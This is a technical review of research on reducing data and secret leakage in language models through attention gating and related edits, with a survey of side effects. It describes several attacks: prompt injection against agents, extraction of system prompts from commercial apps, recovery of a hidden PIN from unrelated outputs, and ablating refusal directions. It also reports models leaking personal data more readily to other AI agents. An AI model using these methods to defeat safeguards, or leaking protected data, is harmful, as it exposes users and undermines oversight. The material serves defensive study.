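The PATCH paper concludes that leakage comes from identifiable connections. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* concludes instead that memorisation is spread across attention, because removing different sets of heads suppressed it. Neither experiment settles the question. In the pruning experiment, removing random heads worked almost as well as removing chosen ones. The PATCH experiment didn't test cutting the same number of random connections, so the fall in recall doesn't show that the chosen connections are specific to personal data.

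### Comparing the results

| | *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* | Menta and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they suppress | 24–61% of attention heads | Attention to other positions, in one layer or a quarter of the layers | Connections shared by three types of personal data |
| How they choose it | Heads that one benchmark doesn't need | Depth, after trying every layer | Estimated effect on predicting the personal data |
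| Change in leakage | 64–91% fewer passages recited | Nearly no exact recitation with the last quarter bypassed | Recall 80–86% lower (abstract: up to 65%) |
| Change in utility | Little change or a small gain on the same benchmark | Smallest loss when bypassing the last quarter | Perplexity up by about one point or less in GPT-2 Medium and Large |
| Parameters | 1.5–6.9 billion | 1.3–12 billion | 0.1–1.7 billion |

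The percentages don't show which method works best, because the experiments tested different attacks and counted different kinds of leak. The pruning and bypass experiments gave the attacker the exact opening of a passage, while the PATCH experiments gave the attacker no prompt. Within the bypass experiments, GPT-Neo received 150 tokens of each passage and Pythia received only 32. A recited 32-token passage might be a software licence that harms nobody, and PATCH counts a nationality as a leak even when it identifies no one.

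The perplexities were measured on different texts, so a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing in each case. A fair comparison would test all three methods on the same model, using the same passages and measures of writing quality.

### Are redundant heads free to remove?

The pruned models in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* matched or beat the originals' perplexity on WikiText. The removed heads may still matter for other kinds of text, because the paper chose its gates using a separate part of WikiText. With up to 1,200 gates to adjust, the training may have specialised the models in Wikipedia articles, which would also explain why perplexity improved.

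Which heads a model can spare depends on the benchmark. In Pythia-2.8B, the gates removed 396 heads when the researchers chose them on WikiText but only 249 on LAMBADA, so at least 147 of the heads removed on WikiText were kept on LAMBADA. The published scores don't show how the WikiText-pruned model does on LAMBADA, or the reverse, and they don't cover factual recall or reasoning over long prompts. These gaps matter because a test of simple arithmetic alone would have made the retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B look redundant.

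Menta and colleagues similarly found that bypassing attention generally hurt performance more on language tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short story, than on questions about science or physical tasks.

Pruning without a benchmark to guide it more clearly harms the model. Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, removed the smallest weights, rather than whole heads, from Pythia models. In Pythia-12B, pruning only the attention weights reduced the share of passages recited from 2.2% to 0.8%, more than any other option they tried, but it also did the most damage, raising perplexity from 7.42 to 10.79. Pruning the last quarter of the layers reduced recitation to 1.0% and raised perplexity only to 8.33. This agrees with the bypass results that intervening in late layers does less damage, though it still does some.

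### What remains after recitation stops

A model that no longer reproduces a passage exactly may still reveal its content. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests this with a steering method, which edits internal states instead of gating attention. In Pythia-2.8B, a weak edit reduced exact reproduction from 53.5% to 24.8% of outputs. However, the share of outputs that were close to the original in meaning but not identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. A strong edit lowered both shares, to 10.7% and 25.9%. Some of this similarity is not leakage, since any sensible continuation will resemble the original, but a paraphrase of a medical record could be as harmful as a quotation.

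Later training can also make memorised data easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), three models with 8 to 671 billion parameters received further training on factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, they revealed more of the email addresses they had already memorised. They never produced addresses from a control set they hadn't seen, so they were recalling addresses, not just guessing more often. None of these models had attention gates, but the result suggests that developers who keep training a gated model would need to repeat the extraction test each time.

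## Does gating stop the contents of a prompt from leaking?

Researchers have rarely tested whether gating stops a model from leaking a secret in its prompt, though they have tested gating on several similar problems. The most direct evidence comes from switching off individual attention heads, and it suggests that doing so can cause a leak as well as prevent one.

### What single heads do to a forbidden word

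*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that nine open models assigned to a banned word as the next token after a prompt. Each prompt contained a topic, the banned word and then up to 1,024 tokens of other text. For example, one prompt was an instruction to write about farm animals without using the word "sheep", followed by text about cows and pigs.

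When each of the roughly 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct was switched off in turn, most made almost no difference, but a few changed the banned word's logit by up to 4 in either direction. A rise of 4 makes the word about 55 times as probable relative to a token whose logit stays the same. Between 15 and 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80% of the total push towards the banned word.

The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17. Since the ranges overlap, bypassing a module in layer 12 or 13 could remove both kinds. The head in Llama 3.1 8B that attended more to a concept when the prompt banned it is in layer 14, where amplifying heads are common in the closely related Llama 3. Its location makes it a slightly better candidate for gating, but most heads in those layers have very little effect.

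Mann and colleagues suggest intervening on the amplifying heads but didn't try it. They also measured the probability of a single word and generated no text. Their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the longest stretches of other text. A word that has just appeared in a prompt tends to be more probable anyway, so some of the amplifying heads may be ordinary copying heads unrelated to the ban. Closing those heads would interfere with copying in general.

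The other test of single heads produced an actual leak. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studied whether models leak personal data more often when the prompt describes the recipient as another AI agent. Across four large models and 222 scenarios, most of them direct requests for personal data, the share of plain-text replies that leaked rose from 83% with a human recipient to 95% with an agent.

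A search for a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found that 229 of the model's 1,024 attention heads were more active when the recipient was human. Setting one of these, head 22 in layer 24, to zero made the model leak a Social Security number to a human. Copying activations from the human version of a prompt into the agent version made the model protect the data again.

El Yagoubi and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it comes from the model least prone to the effect. The paper gives no count of the prompts on which it worked and no comparison with zeroing other heads, so the leak might come from general damage to the model. But the result is consistent with the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2.

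### Learned key gates

Training can instead choose which heads to gate. Shilov and colleagues tested this most fully, but they measured prompt injection rather than leakage. They count an attack as successful if an instruction hidden in untrusted text takes over an agent, whatever the instruction asks for. Some injections ask for private data, so blocking them can prevent a leak. However, the gates limit attention to untrusted text, and a secret such as "violin" normally sits in the trusted system prompt, so these gates would do little to prevent the leak in the violin story.

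Each training example contains a user's request, an injected instruction in the untrusted part of the prompt, and two replies. The preferred reply, y⁺, follows the user, and the rejected reply, y⁻, follows the injection. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the gates to minimise:

loss = −log σ(β [log (P(y⁺) ÷ P₀(y⁺)) − log (P(y⁻) ÷ P₀(y⁻))])

P is the probability that the gated model gives a reply, P₀ is the original model's probability for the same reply, and β is a constant. The gates all start at the same value, which softmax cancels, so both ratios begin at 1. The loss falls as the ratio for the preferred reply grows relative to the ratio for the other reply. The formula doesn't specify any heads, so training determines which to gate and how strongly. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, training adjusts 18,432 numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign, a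 competing defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of data.

To see whether the choice of heads matters, Shilov and colleagues also tried a uniform gate, which lowers attention to untrusted text equally in every head. In the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, an agent has to complete a user's task with tools whose output may contain an attack. The figures are percentages for GPT-OSS-20B under attack.

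| Gate | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, moderate | 60.8 | 11.1 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| Uniform, strong | 50.8 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| Uniform, very strong | 22.6 | under 0.4 | 2.7 | under 0.4 |
| Learned | 59.6 | 1.1 | 50.2 | 8.9 |
| Learned, stricter version | – | – | 45.9 | 3.9 |

On AgentDojo, the learned gates stopped slightly more attacks than the strong uniform gate and completed almost as many tasks as the moderate one. The comparison favours the learned gates a little, because Shilov and colleagues trained several sets at different learning rates and could pick a suitable one for each row, but the gap is still large. A rule that limits attention to "violin" equally in every head would probably harm performance more than gates whose strength is learned for each head.

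Learned gates can still reduce the number of tasks a model completes. In Llama-3.3-70B, they cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 23.1% to 0.9% and slightly raised the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. On AgentDyn, they cut successful attacks from 18.5% to 1.4%, but tasks completed without an attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. SecAlign raised task completion without an attack to 41.7% on the same model, so resisting injection doesn't have to reduce it.

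The gates held up well against attackers that adapt. One test used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rewrite injections until they worked. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against SecAlign and 10% against the gated model. Attackers with access to the model's internals reached a 50% success rate with an attack developed specifically against the gates, but they needed about three times as much computation as against the other two models.

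Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately on emails containing injected instructions. The original model warned the user about the injection in 11% of cases. The rate was 28% with only the attention-raising gates on, under 4% with only the attention-lowering gates on, and about 3% with all the gates on. So a model may need to attend to a dangerous passage to recognise it. The same could be true of secrets, since a model that can't attend to the secret word "violin" can't check whether its story gives the word away.

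### How many heads carry a short passage?

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "leakage" to mean the return of a model's thinking mode when the prompt has turned it off, rather than the disclosure of a secret. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a no-thinking mode, which the prompt selects by ending with an empty four-token reasoning section. After reinforcement learning in no-thinking mode, Qwen3-8B solved 43% of 90 competition mathematics problems, up from 17%, but its answers also became longer and more like those of its thinking mode. When the researchers reset the part of the model's internal states that separates the two modes, 75% of the gain disappeared, which suggests that much of the apparent new ability was the thinking mode returning.

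The study shows how a model picks up information from a short passage at a known position. In the original models, Zhu and colleagues removed all attention from the response to the four tokens, which is a key gate with u = −∞. They then measured how far the models' next-token predictions moved from those of the no-thinking mode towards those of the thinking mode, where 100% would mean an exact match with the thinking mode.

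| Heads gated | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| The 5% that attend most to the four tokens | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| A random 5% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| The 1% that attend most | 53% | 42% | 25% |
| A random 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

In the 8B model, gating the 5% of heads chosen by attention weight (about 58 of 1,152) had most of the effect of gating every head, while gating random heads had almost none. Attention weight was a good way to choose heads here, unlike in the toy model, where the head that attended most to "violin" suppressed the word.

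The same heads also accounted for much of the change that reinforcement learning had made. Zhu and colleagues copied one head's output from the trained model into the original model. For head 19 in layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, this alone reproduced 44% of the shift towards the thinking mode. That head gives about a quarter of its attention to the four tokens. The effects of different heads can't simply be added together, so this doesn't mean that two or three heads explain the whole shift.

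But gating the four tokens released the behaviour they were holding back. Gating an instruction such as "do not reveal the word" might likewise release the secret, and in a short prompt the instruction and the secret may be only a few tokens apart. The four tokens are also an easy case because they come at the end of the prompt, where no later prompt tokens can absorb their information and pass it on. A secret at the start of a system prompt may have hundreds of tokens after it. The models in these tests also read fixed texts and wrote nothing, so the figures describe changes in their predictions, not in finished answers.

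### Secrets in cached messages

Bai and Eisner (2025) test those indirect routes in *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*. Their system speeds up groups of agents by storing each message's keys and values once and letting every agent reuse them. This can leak private text, because the stored keys and values also reflect whatever private text the agent that wrote the message could see.

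One experiment measured this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two agents, Alice and Bob, ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Each had a private system prompt and made a private plan. They talked for two rounds, then each chose whether to cooperate or defect. Bob could never attend to Alice's private text, as if a perfect key gate covered it. In the ordinary version of the game, the model reprocessed Alice's messages for Bob without her private text. In the cached version, Bob received the keys and values that the model had computed while Alice was writing. The table shows how often Bob cooperated over 500 test games.

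| Alice's private instruction | Ordinary | Cached | Cached, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 63.9% | 76.8% |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Always defect | 72.8% | 46.7% | 68.3% |

Caching made Bob less cooperative whatever Alice's instruction was, so part of the drop did not depend on the instruction. The difference between the last two rows is more informative. Bob cooperated 14.9 points more often with a cooperating Alice than with a defecting one in the ordinary version, and 31.5 points more often in the cached version. Some of this increase may have come from the conversation itself, which could differ between the two versions once the agents started talking. To check the cache more directly, Bai and Eisner re-encoded Alice's messages so that they reflected only her system prompt. Adding "always defect" to that prompt still made Bob far more likely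 to defect.

Yet when they asked Bob to predict Alice's choice, they found no evidence that he could identify her strategy. The private text affected his behaviour without giving him anything he could report. This looks rather like a thematic leak, which a test based only on a model's answers about the private text would not detect.

Fine-tuning reduced the difference between the two rows to 15.6 points, close to the ordinary version. It trained the model to behave as it would without the cache, but Alice's private information may still be in the stored keys and values, and Bai and Eisner warn that fine-tuning gives no strict guarantee. As with a key gate that switches on late, only reprocessing the text prevents this leak, and that loses the time saved by caching. A gate that blocks all attention to a passage from the start, in every layer, does keep its contents from leaking. In *What the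 Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026), models recovered none of eight facts from a passage blocked this way, compared with all eight normally, but they couldn't use the passage for anything else either.

### System prompts

Blocking everything doesn't work when the secret is the system prompt, because the model needs the prompt to do its job. These prompts leak easily. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, attacked 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and extracted the system prompts of 1,064, or 89%. About half of the applications that leaked had an instruction against revealing the prompt. In 1.6% of them, the prompt contained access details such as passwords for other services. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions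 of ChatGPT were vulnerable.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the average attention that the output gives to each token of the defensive instruction with the average it gives to each token of the attack:

defence ratio = attention to instruction ÷ (attention to instruction + attention to attack)

If the averages are 0.001 and 0.004, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, and the difference appeared as early as the first output token. The paper calls this "attention drift" and treats it as a root cause of the leaks.

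The evidence that attention causes the model to obey is weaker. A model may attend to a request because it is already going to obey it. The researchers also mostly used attention in the last layer, after nearly all of the computation that leads to the reply. Part of their explanation is that tokens in the attack more often have positive attention scores, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a score's sign means nothing by itself.

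The AREA defence inserts a short series of trained vectors after the defensive instruction. The vectors are trained to increase attention to the instruction at the first output token, produce a set refusal phrase in response to attacks, and leave behaviour on normal requests unchanged. AREA isn't a gate, because it gives the heads extra vectors to attend to without changing how they compute attention. It also aims to strengthen attention to the instruction, whereas a key gate on a secret would weaken attention to the secret.

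An evaluator model scored how much of the system prompt each reply revealed and how useful the normal replies were, both from 1 to 10. With only a defensive instruction added, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.1 for leakage and 7.6 for usefulness. With AREA, leakage fell to 1.4 and usefulness only to 7.1. Two earlier defences, which replace the written system prompt with learned vectors, leaked slightly less (1.1) but scored 4.4 and 5.3 for usefulness. Since training also teaches the refusal phrase directly, these results don't show how much the extra attention contributed. Adding a key gate with a positive bias on the instruction, and changing nothing else, would test this more directly.

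AREA also gave less protection against a persistent attacker. In the hardest test, an attacker model kept rewriting its requests, and the researchers selected the best ones by comparing the replies with the true system prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. After 90 rounds, the replies were about as close in meaning to the system prompt as an undefended model's replies usually are, although most paraphrased or summarized it and few repeated its wording. Training AREA with a different setting restored some of the protection.

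### Private data in a model's reasoning

For comparison, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, edited the residual stream instead of attention. They address private data in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as a user's health details in reasoning about a restaurant booking. They averaged the model's internal states separately over examples that leaked and examples that didn't, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of leaking. They then shifted the last prompt token's state along this direction once, in the final layer.

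| Model | Reasoning that leaked, before → after | Usefulness of answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% → 59.5% | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.5% → 31.6% | 0.76 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% → 5.3% | 0.11 → 0.11 |

These reductions are modest, and QwQ still leaked in most cases. The smallest model leaked little to begin with, but it was also of little use at the task. Any reduction is surprising because no layer comes after the final one. If the edit follows that layer's attention, it can affect the rest of the reasoning only by changing the first token the model writes. A different first token might well lead to reasoning that reveals less, but the private data would remain just as available to every attention head. A key gate could limit that access throughout the reasoning. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same leak.

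### Leaks too small to see

Secrets can leak even when no single output reveals them. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, told the model not to reveal it and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it by one digit.

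The attacker in this test has a copy of the model and uses it to calculate how probable the observed lists would be if each of the 10,000 possible PINs were in the prompt. The best guess is the PIN that makes the lists most probable. Using about 20 lists, this method found 24 of 50 PINs exactly and placed 36 of the 50 among its top five guesses.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three remedies, none of which was an attention gate. The first was a stricter prompt that warned of a leakage audit. With a single list to go on, they picked the right condition out of five 79% of the time under the ordinary secrecy instruction and 44% of the time under the stricter prompt, still above the 20% expected from guessing. The second remedy, removing a direction associated with the PIN from the middle layers, lowered accuracy by up to 50 points but made little difference on average across the settings they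 tried. The third, adding random noise to the scores of digit tokens, worked best. They recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with stronger noise. The stronger noise raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.3 to 10.3.

A partial gate would probably only slow this attack down. Each list shifts the evidence slightly towards the true PIN, and the random variation between lists averages out as the attacker collects more. If a gate halved the shift, the attacker would need about four times as many lists to reach the same confidence, for example 80 instead of 20. To stop the attack, a gate would have to remove all of the PIN's influence on the lists. Fairoze and colleagues, who extracted protected numbers from commercial models, similarly conclude that mathematical guarantees on the generation process may be necessary.

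This attack works in fewer situations than the violin leak because it requires the model's weights and, in these tests, numerical output. Scoring the lists with a different model worked much less well.

### Thematic leaks

No published study appears to have tested attention gating against thematic leaks. Holtzman and West changed only the prompts, and Ramnauth and Scassellati measured attention to banned concepts without switching off any heads. The tests of single heads checked for literal leaks of a banned word or a Social Security number.

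The experiment looks feasible. Shilov and colleagues have already trained key gates on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and Holtzman and West found a clear leak in a Llama model of that size. One could mark the secret's tokens as their own class and train the gates on pairs of stories, one written with the secret in the prompt and one without, with the latter as the preferred story. The two-choice test would then show whether readers can still pick out the secret.

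The main difficulty is choosing the training data. If every example rewards ignoring the secret, the easiest solution is to close every gate on it, which amounts to deleting the word from the prompt. The examples would also need tasks that depend on the secret, such as answering yes or no when a player in a guessing game names a word. If the secret were "violin", the gates would have to let the model check guesses against it while keeping strings and bows out of its stories. It is unknown whether different attention heads do these two jobs.

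## What side effects do these interventions have?

If the attention heads that check guesses against a secret word also carry it into stories, gating them will stop the leak but also spoil the guessing game. Other side effects are harder to predict. Later parts of the model can compensate for the change, related behaviours can shift, and attention can move away from words the model needs. Some apparent successes may also be side effects, because almost any large disturbance to the model makes the secret word less probable.

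### Heads with several jobs

Researchers often learn what an attention head does from a single task, such as answering multiple-choice questions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from Anthropic that shows what a head does across a broad sample of text. They found that what heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 did across such a sample rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested.

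Researchers had previously studied an early-layer head that helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to a previous one. It also links the pieces of years and long words. The tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for 1987 to 1999. Gating this head to stop a model from revealing birth years might therefore disturb the line breaks in its poems, and would do little for anyone born in 1990. Luger and colleagues didn't switch the head off, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

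A narrower gate might avoid some of the damage, because a head can write the results of different jobs in different directions. In this head, the three jobs formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. An engineer could therefore try removing only the directions used for one job.

That wouldn't work for another head in the study. Earlier research had linked it to choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the text on which it was most active contained such a question. It also helped the model classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers, and its activity formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single, very general function, copying whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant. If a head like this copied "violin" into a story, closing it would also interfere with much of the copying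 the model is supposed to do.

A third head attends from a place to places that don't belong with it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

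This is a real example of an indirect route like the one through the full stop in the violin story. A key gate on place names would miss the "a", and gating every "a" would also affect thousands of others that have nothing to do with Zambia.

### Components that compensate

Self-repair is what researchers call it when later components make up for part of what an ablation removes. It is the difference between two changes:

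self-repair = change in the token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of "violin" and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how other layers respond when one attention layer's output is replaced. They gave a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and used the unembedding to calculate how much each layer added to the top token's logit. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured every layer again. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it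 less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

With that much repair, a gate that removed 2 points from the logit of "violin" would lower the final logit by only 0.6. Relative to other tokens, the word would be about half as probable as before, instead of about a seventh. This estimate may overstate the problem for secrets, because the experiment tracked the token the model was about to write, and a model keeping a secret usually ranks some other word highest.

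The amount of repair also varies greatly from token to token. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text. Later components made up for part of the loss on average, but sometimes they overcorrected, and the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A gate that lowers a secret's logit on one prompt might therefore raise it on another.

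Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the final vector by its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 gains about 0.3, as much as the self-repair in the example above. For one head in a small Pythia model, zero ablation shrank the divisor on every token tested, compared with 99% of tokens for mean ablation and 91% when the replacement came from other text. Across many layers, this effect made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, although Rushing and Nanda regard that figure as rough. Setting a head gate to zero is therefore likely to have this side effect even if no later component responds to the secret.

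Some backup heads do almost nothing until other heads are ablated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the three heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy a name in sentences about two people. The correct name originally led the other name by 2.57 logits, and ablating all three heads changed that lead by only 0.28 logits because eight known backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times the damage expected from adding up the separate effects.

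The researchers prove that a backup of this kind can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. Their method therefore measures each head twice:

growth = effect of ablating the head after the main heads are gone − effect of ablating it before

When heads were ranked by this growth, a known backup ranked above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most closely matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Ablating these sets instead lowered the 94% to 40%, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. After closing a set of gates on "violin", an engineer could measure the remaining heads in the same way to find any that have taken over.

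The word "backup" suggests that a component notices a failure and steps in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair was there all along. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and in each model they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the effect on the answer. Then they varied the signal in those neurons gradually. The contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

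contribution = baseline + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal doesn't favour either answer, and −1 when it matches the signal for the opposite answer. A component with a negative γ always works against the signal, in proportion to the signal's strength. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 52 clearly worked against the signal and 16 reinforced it. Those proportions don't describe models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights favour or oppose words such as "true" and "false".

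If secrets work the same way, even partly closing a gate will trigger compensation, because there is no threshold below which it stays off. The compensation should be partly predictable, though. γ tended to be larger when a component's input weights more closely matched what the neurons wrote, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

The λ scale also shows that the same gate setting can mean very different things on different prompts. Suppose a component's activation is 5 when the secret is "violin" and 3 when it is "cactus". The neutral value is then 4, and the activation is 4 + λ.

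| Setting | Activation | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Gate fully open | 5 | 1 |
| Gate at 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Value copied from the "cactus" run | 3 | −1 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Gate fully closed | 0 | −4 |

Setting the gate to 0.8 is enough to remove what distinguishes the two secrets. Closing it completely sends later layers a signal four times as far from neutral as the signal for "cactus", in the opposite direction from "violin". The effect is hard to predict because this signal falls outside the range from −1 to 1 where the linear relationship holds. The model might start to avoid violins conspicuously, which would itself be a leak.

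Larger models may have more backups. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that redundancy grows with model size because training data has a layered structure. If so, a gate that works on an 8-billion-parameter model could fail on a much larger one.

### Behaviours that share directions

The previous side effects arise within the behaviour being edited, but an edit can also unintentionally alter other behaviours. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured this for refusals. They collected requests in five categories: harmful content, copyright, sexual content, deception and other policy violations. For each category, they compared a model's internal states when the prompt told it to comply and when the prompt told it to refuse,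 and took the two main directions of difference. Removing these directions from the residual stream should change how the model handles that category.

The measure was the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus the log-probability of "COMPLY". The table shows the average size of the change over the last 12 layers.

| Model | Targeted category | Other four categories | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
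| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The other categories changed over 90% as much as the targeted one. The effects were also lopsided. In Gemma, removing the directions for deception greatly changed how the model handled sexual and harmful content, but removing the directions for those categories had little effect on how it handled deception. Large side effects occurred mainly when two categories shared directions and the edited one was also closely tied to the model's final choice to refuse or comply.

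This result is less surprising than it looks in the table. All five categories end in the same choice, whether to refuse, and the edits removed directions that included the shared signal for that choice. An edit that makes a model less likely to refuse copyright requests would therefore affect other refusals too. Sharma and colleagues took the shared signal out of the directions when they measured how much the categories overlapped, but not when they intervened.

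The random control is also weaker than it looks, because removing two random directions barely changes the vector. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, they contain on average only about 0.05% of its squared length, while the learned directions probably contain much more. The control shows that removing two arbitrary directions isn't enough to cause the effect, but not that an equally large random disturbance would be harmless.

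The most likely side effect of reducing leakage is damage to refusal in general. A model may use some of the same directions when it declines to reveal a password and when it declines to write malware. Anyone who edits a "leaking" direction, as Batra and colleagues did for private data in a model's reasoning, should check whether the model still refuses what it refused before. Editing the direction for a single word such as "violin" is probably safer for refusal, although that direction overlaps with the directions for related words.

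### Attention that moves to the wrong words

Another kind of damage happens when an intervention changes what a head attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied query steering, which adds a fixed vector r to a head's query in order to encourage a trait such as truthfulness. The score of each position j then changes by:

u_j = λ (r · k_j) ÷ √d

Here λ is the steering strength, not the signal strength it denoted above. Under this formula, query steering is equivalent to a key gate with a different bias for each token. Only the differences between these biases affect the head's attention, and nobody chooses them directly because they depend on how r lines up with each key.

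In ordinary tasks, a few words matter much more than the rest. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these to the many tokens that had received little. In one example, a steered model solving a word problem output "the cost of the pizza is not provided", although the price was in the prompt.

Luo and colleagues then removed the parts of the steering vector that most affected the difference in score between important and unimportant words, but only in the 20% of heads most at risk. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B in percent.

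| Test | No steering | Query steering | Corrected steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common-sense endings | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Finding a fact in 1,000 tokens | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Finding a fact in 16,000 tokens | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 |

The correction kept over 95% of the intended effect on the model's behaviour, which is good evidence that misplaced attention caused much of the damage. But the uncorrected figures show steering at its most harmful, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best on each steering task without regard to the cost. (The last two rows come from a different kind of steering, which told the model to put its answers in quotation marks.)

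Steering hardly affected retrieval from prompts of 1,000 tokens but lowered it by about 25 points at 16,000. Longer prompts contain more unimportant words, so even a small increase in each one's attention score can take a lot of attention from the one sentence that matters. Most of the experiments on gates used prompts much shorter than 16,000 tokens.

A key gate on "violin" should do less harm of this kind. Within a gated head, the other words' shares of attention stay in proportion to each other, so the price of the pizza doesn't lose attention relative to the words around it. The gate can still do harm when the secret is an important word, as in the guessing game, or when software marks too much of the prompt as secret. Gated heads also change the vectors that later heads use for their queries, so the proportions can change in those later heads.

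When Luo and colleagues tried to prevent every shift in attention, query steering stopped working. It works only if attention moves, so engineers can only limit where attention goes. They could check a gate the same way, by measuring how much attention the important words receive on ordinary tasks before and after the gate closes.

### Effects that carry over into later turns

*FlowKV* (2025) describes how a chatbot keeps keys and values from one turn of a conversation to the next. An intervention changes the vectors from which higher layers compute their keys and values, so the stored ones are altered too. In the next turn, the model reads these altered keys and values while the intervention acts again.

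Suppose the intervention adds a disturbance of 1 at each turn, and half of the disturbance from one turn carries over to the next. The disturbance is 1 in the first turn, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and it never exceeds 2. If 90% carries over instead, it reaches about 6.5 by the tenth turn. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows how an intervention that looks harmless in a single exchange could become harmful in a long conversation.

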